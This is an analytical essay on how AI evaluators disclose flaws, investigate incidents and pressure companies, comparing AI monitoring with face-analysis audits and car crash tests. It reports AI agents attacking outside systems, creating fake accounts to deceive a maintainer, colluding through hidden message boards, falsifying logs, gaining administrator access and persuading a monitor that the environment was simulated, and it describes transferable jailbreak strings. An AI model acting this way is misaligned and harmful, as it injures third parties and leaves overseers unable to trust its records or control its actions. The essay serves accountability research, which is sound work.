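The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced these decisions in 2026. It is a government body, but a nonprofit would have faced the same ones. Between 25 and 28 July it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, deliberately allowing internet access and leaving Anthropic's usual filters off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes a run in which the model tried to add malicious code to a stranger's project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer rejected the code, the model created fake accounts to vouch for it.

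AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, and helped remove what the model had left behind and notify affected users. Anthropic then reran the episode from different points, with small changes, and published the results on 23 October. When researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that it could harm real people, the chance that the model would attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack had begun, the model abandoned it in only 2% of reruns, or 5% if researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

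Security researchers have long handled software flaws through a similar process called coordinated disclosure. The finder confirms that the flaw is real, tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. The maker gets time to protect its users but cannot suppress the report, because the finder can publish once the deadline passes.

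Verifying a reported flaw is harder with AI because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a prompt defeats a safeguard on 5% of attempts, a developer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing the failure. So whoever reports it needs to supply the exact prompt, the model version, the settings and the number of attempts.

It is also harder to say when a developer has repaired an AI flaw, because retraining a model may only make the behaviour rarer, whereas a software patch can remove a flaw completely. Anthropic recreated another of Mythos 5's attacks in a simulation, where the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models still did so in roughly 30%. That is a large improvement, but a software maker would not consider a flaw patched if attacks still succeeded that often.

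A deadline also works only if the finder controls the evidence. Someone who finds a flaw in a program on their own computer can publish it even if the maker objects. But an investigator who works from a company's logs, under a contract that lets the company redact them, can't threaten to publish in the same way.

### Flaws that several companies share

The same flaw may affect AI models from companies that have never worked together. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to compute strings of odd characters that made a model comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI and Google, whose weights the researchers had never seen, though they rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude. This is probably because developers train similar designs on overlapping text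 and teach them to refuse in similar ways. Some companies also build products on the same open-weight model, so their products share its flaws.

Different companies can also use the same faulty test. ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, accidentally included tasks that nobody could solve by the permitted method. Any other developer that ran it would have given its own agents the same tasks. One partner, the security firm Irregular, built all the exercises in which Claude models broke into outside systems because of a misconfigured internet connection. Irregular has also tested OpenAI's models, though this does not mean the same mistake occurred there.

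When a flaw affects several developers, reporting it to only one may leave the others exposed, especially after that developer announces its fix. But telling them all makes a leak more likely. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed standard flaw reports and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, instead propose that developers receive safety information from others only if they contribute their own. This gives companies a reason to take part, but a company that refuses, and its customers, might not learn of a flaw that its competitors have already fixed. For an urgent flaw, it seems more sensible to warn everyone affected, and to make only detailed research conditional on contributing.

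### What incident databases count

The industry-backed Partnership on AI established the AI Incident Database, which collects mainly news reports of harm. Editors group reports about the same event into one incident and record who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Annotators then use several classification schemes to label details such as the type of harm, the sector and the likely technical failure.

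In 2024 the database held more than 2,000 reports, but Kolt and colleagues complained that it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out vulnerabilities and near misses. The database's definition of an incident includes events that nearly caused harm, so near misses are probably absent partly because they seldom reach the news.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. Its software scans news articles, groups those about the same event and sorts the events by severity, type of harm, industry and the people affected. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm.

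Because both collections rely heavily on the press, their counts depend on more than the number of harmful events:

recorded incidents = events × share noticed × share made public × share collected

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events in a year, people notice 20% of them, and 10% of those become public. A database that collects every public case would record 20 incidents. If journalists then became more interested and the public share doubled, it would record 40, even though AI had done no more harm.

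In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 evaluation runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Two of the victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A fourth incident, from January, became public only in September. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a sudden rise in July, even though some of them happened months earlier.

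Other incidents are not counted until a journalist finds them. According to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but said he could not be sure, because companies report such events voluntarily.

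Incident counts also depend on what is treated as one incident. Anthropic counted four runs that attacked the same target as one incident, so its four incidents involved seven runs. At OpenAI, about 700 agents took part in a single attack. Comparing rates can also mislead. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, whereas AISI saw unauthorised actions in about one run in five. Most of that gap must exist because Anthropic searched a huge archive, while AISI repeated one exercise on one model with open internet access.

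A researcher can use these databases to find precedents or to show that a type of harm has occurred. To measure a trend, the researcher would also need to know how hard people had looked for incidents, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will report more of them than one that doesn't.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

News reports rarely explain why an AI system acted as it did. On 28 July 2026 METR proposed that companies log serious misbehaviour by their agents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains the proposal.

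Investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause in the models' training. To do so, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

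OpenAI agreed to a narrower inquiry the next day. It had taken at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which by then had contacted the FBI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

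The agreement listed seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the misbehaviour's causes in training and whether the agents might do something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix its problems.

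The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of a hidden message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be looking for information about how the benchmark would score them. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. In a few cases an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

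Other inquiries could copy the investigators' check for missing records. On their second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found only three of their authors in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and also found most of the authors missing. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, in which the investigators traced 93 of another 100 messages to the exact action and six more to a probable author.

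The investigators could not fully trust the records they did receive. In about 7% of transcripts, they found that agents had experimented with falsifying the log to show a different command from the one they had run. All the cases they found were small tests, but a more successful deception might have left no trace. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board before OpenAI copied it, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered some messages. In October, METR argued that companies should protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure, according to its *Updates*.

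The three investigators could not read all the evidence themselves. The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about thirty working years to read. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

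Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times story carried in The Indian Express. In one case, an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description. The first analysis agent did not make the deception clear, and a second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators checked what they could by hand and warned that other errors probably remained.

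They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They also had to accept the dates OpenAI chose, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, before that period began, and broke further into OpenAI's own systems after it ended. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that this later breach was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

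OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole two months, but METR had not seen it beforehand and did not verify it. In response to criticism, OpenAI said that it had invited the researchers and supported publication, and that it would use the experience to improve later inquiries. METR's president also raised the case in written testimony to the US Senate.

The inquiry gives good evidence about how the agents behaved during the attack but very little about why OpenAI's training produced such agents or whether the company has prevented a repeat.

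### The inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, is broader. It covers all four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during the misconfigured exercises. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

| | METR's proposal | Inquiry at OpenAI | Inquiry at Anthropic |
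|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first; extendable by agreement |
| Transcripts | Complete records | Mostly from the week of the attack | Includes other periods |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Running the models | All models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Not specified in the announcement |
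| Causes in training | Central question | Excluded | Not specified in the announcement |

The inquiry led Anthropic to the fourth incident before METR had reported anything. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, and the incident was among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic reported no further case of similar severity. Like METR's review at OpenAI, this search relied on an AI reviewer and had a similar weakness. In a separate test, one of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated.

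METR had posted no findings from the inquiry by 23 November, more than ten weeks after the announcement. The Indian Express noted that METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research was separate work. Anthropic had said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed, so the delay may simply mean that METR asked for more time.

### How much to publish

Anthropic's change of mind is a strong argument for publishing detailed evidence. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. After a longer study, it concluded that Claude had disregarded evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Readers of the July summary could not have tested the summary's interpretation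 without the transcripts. Anthropic has since released the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack so that others can build on its analysis.

A transcript of a successful attack may teach someone else how to repeat it, and it may contain passwords, personal data or the names of victims. Anthropic notified the organisations its models had attacked but did not name them publicly. Withholding their names protects the organisations from embarrassment and perhaps from further attacks. It also leaves their customers relying on them to disclose an attack, even though in one incident Claude had downloaded user data in bulk.

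Companies also withhold details to protect their secrets. OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report contained more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased others, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from quotations. The paraphrases kept most of the meaning, but readers can't compare them with the originals to check whether they are too kind or too harsh.

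METR's reports include a standard statement on whether redactions removed anything important. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had made no redactions and that its comments had not changed their conclusions. Anthropic made much heavier cuts to METR's November report and, according to ETV Bharat, said it was still weighing their pros and cons.

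As a compromise, Kolt and colleagues propose giving different readers different amounts of information. Governments would see everything, including plans for future training runs. Other developers and selected independent experts would see information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but no commercially sensitive details of development. Kolt and colleagues admit that these categories overlap, because a method for controlling a model may also reveal how to build a better one. The public would still depend on what these readers chose to publish, but more people could notice a misleading account.

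Giving more people access to sensitive information also gives thieves more targets. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models, and that in a second incident later, someone systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. OpenAI reduced this risk by letting the Hugging Face investigators read the agents' logs only in its offices. As a result, while finishing the report elsewhere, they could not check the logs to confirm some of the episodes they described.

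## Whether publicity makes companies reduce risks

When a monitor publishes a flaw, a critical review or a low grade, the risk falls only if the company acts on it. Monitors hope that it will, because bad publicity can drive away customers, staff or investors. Rishi Bommasani, who helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index, hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Researchers have rarely tested whether publicity has this effect by measuring the same products before and after it. The best evidence of that kind in AI comes from face-analysis software, and there is a longer record for cars.

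### A simple model of the incentive

Imagine a company that knows about a risk in its product and cares only about money. Reducing the risk would cost C. If the company does nothing, there is a chance q that somebody will find the risk and publicise it, and the company would then lose L. It therefore reduces the risk if

C < q × L

In an invented example, the repair cost C is $4 million and the loss L is $6 million, so the company makes the repair only if q is above two-thirds. If q is 0.5, the expected loss is $3 million, which is less than the cost of the repair, and the company does nothing. If monitors look harder and q rises to 0.8, the expected loss is $4.8 million and the company makes the repair.

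Now suppose the repair also delays a release, and the company loses $3 million of business to rivals as a result. C is then $7 million, and the company again does nothing. More monitoring would not help, because publicity would cost the company only $6 million even if it were certain to happen. A monitor would have to make the publicity more damaging or get the rivals to accept the same delay.

A company may also be able to spend less by repairing only what monitors test. With no delay and q still at 0.8, a full repair would cost $4 million and remove the whole expected loss of $4.8 million, a net gain of $0.8 million. If the partial repair cost $1 million and cut the chance of bad publicity to 0.2, it would reduce the expected loss by $3.6 million, a net gain of $2.6 million. The company would choose the partial repair, and much of the danger might remain.

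L also includes only the company's own loss. If publicity about two flaws would hurt the company equally, the company in this model gives them equal attention, even if one is trivial and the other could do a billion dollars of damage to other people.

The model leaves out several reasons a company might act even when the formula predicts it won't. Employees may press for a repair or threaten to leave. Managers may reduce a risk because they think it is right, even if nobody would find out. A company may act early because it expects a law or hopes to make one look unnecessary. But a company can also lower q by publishing less or turning evaluators away, which is often cheaper than any repair. Outsiders rarely know C, q or L, so they cannot use the formula to predict a particular decision. The formula does suggest that publicity should work best on faults that are cheap to repair and easy to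 test again.

### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Unlike most collections at the time, their test photographs included similar numbers of men and women, and of people with lighter and darker skin. The programs almost always classified lighter-skinned men correctly but misclassified up to about 35% of darker-skinned women.

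Gender Shades followed a process much like the one security researchers use to disclose a software flaw. The researchers sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and gave them time to respond. The New York Times reported the results, with the names, in February 2018.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and the small facial recognition company Kairos. In the table, the gap is the percentage-point difference between each program's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

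| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 6.6% |

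All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, though they were still higher than for any other group. The programs from Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively, and no lighter-skinned men.

The timing suggests that the prospect of publicity had an effect before most of the publicity arrived. IBM released its new version after 66 days, and the researchers could present IBM's updated results alongside their own when they launched the study. Microsoft and Megvii took 189 and 190 days. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once helped, because each had to worry that the others would improve first.

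The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody had tested their programs in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast as the named companies' programs from a worse start. The researchers also did not choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the original study. Facial analysis was improving generally, which could account for part of the change at the named companies. Buolamwini was also assessing the effect of her own audit.

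Even so, general progress does not easily explain why the improvement was so concentrated in the groups the audit had highlighted. Microsoft and IBM both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. The audit probably caused much of the change, although this study design cannot show how much.

Amazon later provided something close to a second experiment. The company was defensive at first. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a test of Amazon's facial recognition, the company answered that life would be worse "if we outlawed new technology because some people could choose to abuse the technology". Raji and Buolamwini then named Amazon in their follow-up, and the company released an updated version of the software. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Amazon and Microsoft again in October 2019, using photographs of 80 celebrities,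 and added Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered.

When the programs guessed gender in 2019, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai. The celebrity photographs may be easier than the original ones, so the drop in Amazon's gap from 31.4 points is not an exact measurement. But all three programs were tested on the same celebrities, and only Clarifai's, which nobody had audited, showed a large gap.

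The team also tested the programs on guessing a person's age, counting an answer as correct if it was within eight years. The gap was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. Both companies had nearly eliminated the gap on the task that auditors had publicised, but a large one remained on age guessing, which auditors had not publicised. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to improve only on the tasks they cover. Clarifai fits this explanation slightly less well, because its age gap was 11.2 points, though it was right only 55% of the time overall.

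It is therefore unclear how much the risk to the public fell. Many critics feared that police would arrest the wrong person, a risk that depends on how accurately software matches one face to another, not on how well it guesses gender. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM's effort to make its data more diverse also created a new problem, because it used Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

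The size of the improvement depended on who measured it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident.

In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon said it would pause police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. These decisions did more to prevent wrongful arrests than a better gender classifier could. But they came during nationwide protests for racial equality, so the audits were at most one cause among several.

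### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

The rise in scores is the better evidence that companies respond, because both editions used the same 100 indicators. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company assessed in both years published something new. Several set up internal procedures for answering the index. These changes came within about seven months of the first edition.

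But the team also began asking companies for reports in 2024, so companies may have disclosed more because they were asked directly rather than because a low grade had embarrassed them. The 14 companies that agreed to take part, of the 19 contacted, were probably also more willing to disclose than the other five.

Some of the new information was of little use. Several companies gained points by stating that they used no human labour to create training data. The old rules also gave a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". The team now requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained for.

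These corrections make the fall in 2025 hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the 2024 companies would have scored on the 2025 questions. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Not all of the new rules were stricter. For example, companies now needed to name only their five main data sources of each type, and could earn some points by explaining that a supplier held the information.

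The choice of companies also matters. Four were new to the index in 2025, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. (This is still not a perfect comparison, because the 2024 average included five companies that the team did not score again.)

Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven had lower scores in the second year and two had higher ones. Mistral lost 37 points and OpenAI lost 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six points, which the new questions could easily explain. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved substantially.

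Participation may be a clearer sign of how much pressure the index puts on companies. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Harder questions may have made the report more work, but companies evidently thought refusing would not hurt them much.

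The index still prompted new disclosures from the companies it engaged. After seeing their draft scores in 2025, companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score had risen by 9.71 points by the final edition. Some of the increase probably reflects information the team had overlooked. The study of the White House commitments had found no public information on how 11 of 16 companies protected their model weights, whereas 8 of the 13 companies in the index now disclosed their measures. Wan and colleagues attribute part of this change to the index. However, the two groups of companies differ, and a description of security measures does not show how well they would prevent theft.

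The pattern of scores fits the incentive model fairly well. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Disclosures about training data could be the most expensive, because they might help copyright owners sue. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion, far more than losing a few points on an index is likely to cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources used to build their models.

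IBM earned all 34, so a company can disclose this information if it wants to. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company values transparency rather than industry-wide pressure. If they are right, publishing the scores has had a modest effect.

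The index's third edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it. *What Carries Forward* (2026), a two-author paper, is more recent but narrower. It applied the index's standards to 41 model releases, or groups of similar versions, and checked 24 requirements on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The average release met 8.9 of them. Releases that offered only open weights averaged 5.2, and none met more than 10, while fully open-source or reproducible models averaged 16.1. These figures cannot extend the index's trend, but they show that most of these developers still disclose little about pretraining.

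Even a steady rise in scores would have shown only that companies had become more open. Outsiders could then have found risks more easily, but somebody would still have had to reduce them.

### The small-overlap crash test

Cars are the only case here in which researchers have traced the effect of publicity as far as deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, buys cars, crashes them and publishes ratings, but it cannot ban a model.

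By 2012 almost every car did well in the older IIHS frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier, but drivers were still dying in frontal crashes. An IIHS study had found that about a quarter of serious frontal crashes involved only the front corner of the car. The institute therefore added the small-overlap test, in which 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Such an impact often misses the main frame that normally absorbs the energy.

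When IIHS introduced its small overlap front crash test, only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor, according to its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). In August 2013, half of the small cars tested scored badly. IIHS told carmakers about its research in 2009 but settled the details of the test only about a year before those results. Kia responded that it was proud of its safety record and that the test went well beyond federal requirements, according to Claims Journal's *Half of Small Cars Score Badly on Tougher U.S. Crash Tests* (2013).

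Thirteen of the carmakers had nevertheless redesigned models by November 2014. *Structural Design Strategies for Improved Small Overlap Crashworthiness Performance* (2014) identifies three methods they used: strengthening the passenger compartment, making the fender structures absorb more energy, and adding parts that push the car sideways off the barrier. By June 2016 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which then earned a good rating. Some of the changes made the cars heavier. According to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*, Porsche engineers said they had added 110 pounds to the Cayenne specifically for this test.

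Ratings would probably not have improved without the test, even though carmakers redesign their models every few years anyway. In *Small overlap gap*, IIHS (2016) describes crashing seven small sport utility vehicles (SUVs) on the passenger's side, which the institute did not yet rate. All seven had good ratings on the driver's side, but only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, the Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. A general advance in car design would probably have improved both sides.

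The engineers also crashed two of the seven models on the passenger's side in the older 40% test and found little difference between the sides. IIHS explained that carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and testers in countries that drive on the left put the older test's barrier on the other side, whereas only IIHS ran the small-overlap test.

The one-sided repairs are strong evidence that publicity caused the redesigns and that many carmakers repaired only what IIHS measured. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, was not surprised. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car on the road has a driver. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

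IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017 and later required an acceptable or good result for its highest award. In the first official group of midsize cars, 10 of 13 earned good ratings, according to *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*. By 2023, nearly every vehicle the institute tested was rated good on both sides. Because IIHS kept the driver-side test when it added the new one, it could close the loophole and still track progress. The transparency index changed most of its questions at once, so it could not track progress in the same way.

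IIHS studied frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 to see whether drivers were any safer. After adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, it found that a driver in a good-rated vehicle was 12% less likely to be killed than a driver in a poor-rated one. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones. These figures cover all frontal crashes because federal records did not let the researchers separate out small-overlap crashes, for which the effect is probably larger.

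The 12% figure comes from comparing vehicles with different ratings, and the adjustments may have missed other differences between them. For example, a carmaker that works hard for a good rating may also fit better airbags. IIHS was also evaluating its own programme. But deaths are a much better measure of risk than ratings, and neither of the AI cases has comparable outcome data.

AI developers largely lack the reasons carmakers had to respond to crash-test ratings. Car buyers can compare similar models by their ratings, and engineers can see which part failed, strengthen it and have the car tested again. Every car IIHS tested also already had to meet federal safety standards, so the ratings are good evidence that publicity can reduce risks beyond what binding rules require, but weaker evidence that it can do so without such rules.

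### Companies that did not respond

Some companies have changed little, or become less cautious, while monitors were grading them. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). FLI had graded all four about six months earlier, so the companies knew reviewers would read their policies again.

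The grades gave the companies little reason to reconsider, since only OpenAI's overall grade fell, by one step, and Meta's rose. An overall grade combines dozens of indicators, so a company can weaken an important promise and make up for it elsewhere. IIHS makes this harder for carmakers by publishing a separate rating for each kind of crash and requiring good results in nearly all of them for its top award.

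The weakened promises included the pledges to pause development. Pausing would harm a developer more than anything else a monitor can ask for, since rivals could use the time to overtake it. This resembles the invented example above, in which the company would lose more from delay than it could from publicity. A developer loses far less by correcting a published document, which may be why METR could expect Anthropic to revise its risk report after a critical review.

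The four companies might have weakened their commitments further if nobody had been watching. FLI's grades cannot show whether they would have, because there is no comparison group. Silence soon after a bad result is also weak evidence that a company will never respond. Kia defended its record in 2013, and ten years later almost all new cars passed the test. However, a carmaker may need years to redesign a model, while a developer can rewrite a safety policy in weeks.

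The known cases may give a distorted idea of how often publicity works. Researchers are more likely to return to an audit that attracted attention, as Gender Shades did, than to one that everybody ignored. But a company that quietly fixes a flaw because it fears exposure may leave no public trace, and monitors get no credit for it.

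## Who pays, and what that does to independence

A monitor has to pay its staff even when the public can't see the results of its best work, and whoever provides the money gains some influence. A donor can decide which risks the monitor studies. A company that pays for its own assessment can hire a different monitor the next year. A monitor that refuses company money avoids that threat but depends more on its donors.

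### Foundations and wealthy donors

METR raised far more money in 2026 than in earlier years. In 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC (2026). In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, or $15 million in all. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors may pay a commitment over several years, so these sums are not directly comparable. But even spread over three years, $71 million would be nearly $24 million a year, for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff.

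Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists donations of at least $70,000, discloses about $50 million since 2022, roughly 96% of it from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant in October 2026 was larger than everything it had given Epoch from 2022 to 2025. Coefficient Giving also funds AVERI, the auditing institute behind the AI Assurance Levels, which launched with $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. AVERI named eight funders at launch, including the nonprofits Halcyon Futures and Fathom and the investor Geoff Ralston (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

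A donor on this scale can influence a monitor without asking for any particular result. If Coefficient Giving stopped its grants, Epoch would probably have to drop most of its work, so Epoch's managers have a reason to choose projects that Coefficient Giving will like. Large donors also decide which monitors exist.

Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) maps the ties between donors, AI companies and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and is very concerned about catastrophes from AI. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel about a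 monitor of oil companies with similar ties to BP and Shell. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

These critics suggest that donors with shares in AI companies may want gentle findings. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 and gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Its critical reviews of Anthropic also count against the suspicion. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to add that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. He answers that public trust depends on the structure as well as on anyone's intentions. He quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest: whether a reasonable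 outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". A charity that holds the shares also has more to give away when their price rises.

A few foundations with similar views can also set a narrow agenda. METR plans to spend its new money on autonomous capabilities, recursive self-improvement, monitoring systems, risk assessments and incident investigations. These priorities make sense for someone who fears losing control of AI, but someone more worried about discrimination or lost jobs might choose others. But the forum's members do not all work on the same risks. Transluce, for instance, has evaluated how models behave in conversations about mental health.

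Defenders of the foundations can reply that few others were willing to pay, and that a finding is no less accurate because the donor expected it. That is a good answer when outsiders can repeat the measurement, but a weaker one for a report as heavily redacted as METR's in November. It also does not answer the concern about the agenda, because nobody can check research that was never done for lack of a donor. Donors with different worries could fill those gaps without taking anything away from METR or Epoch.

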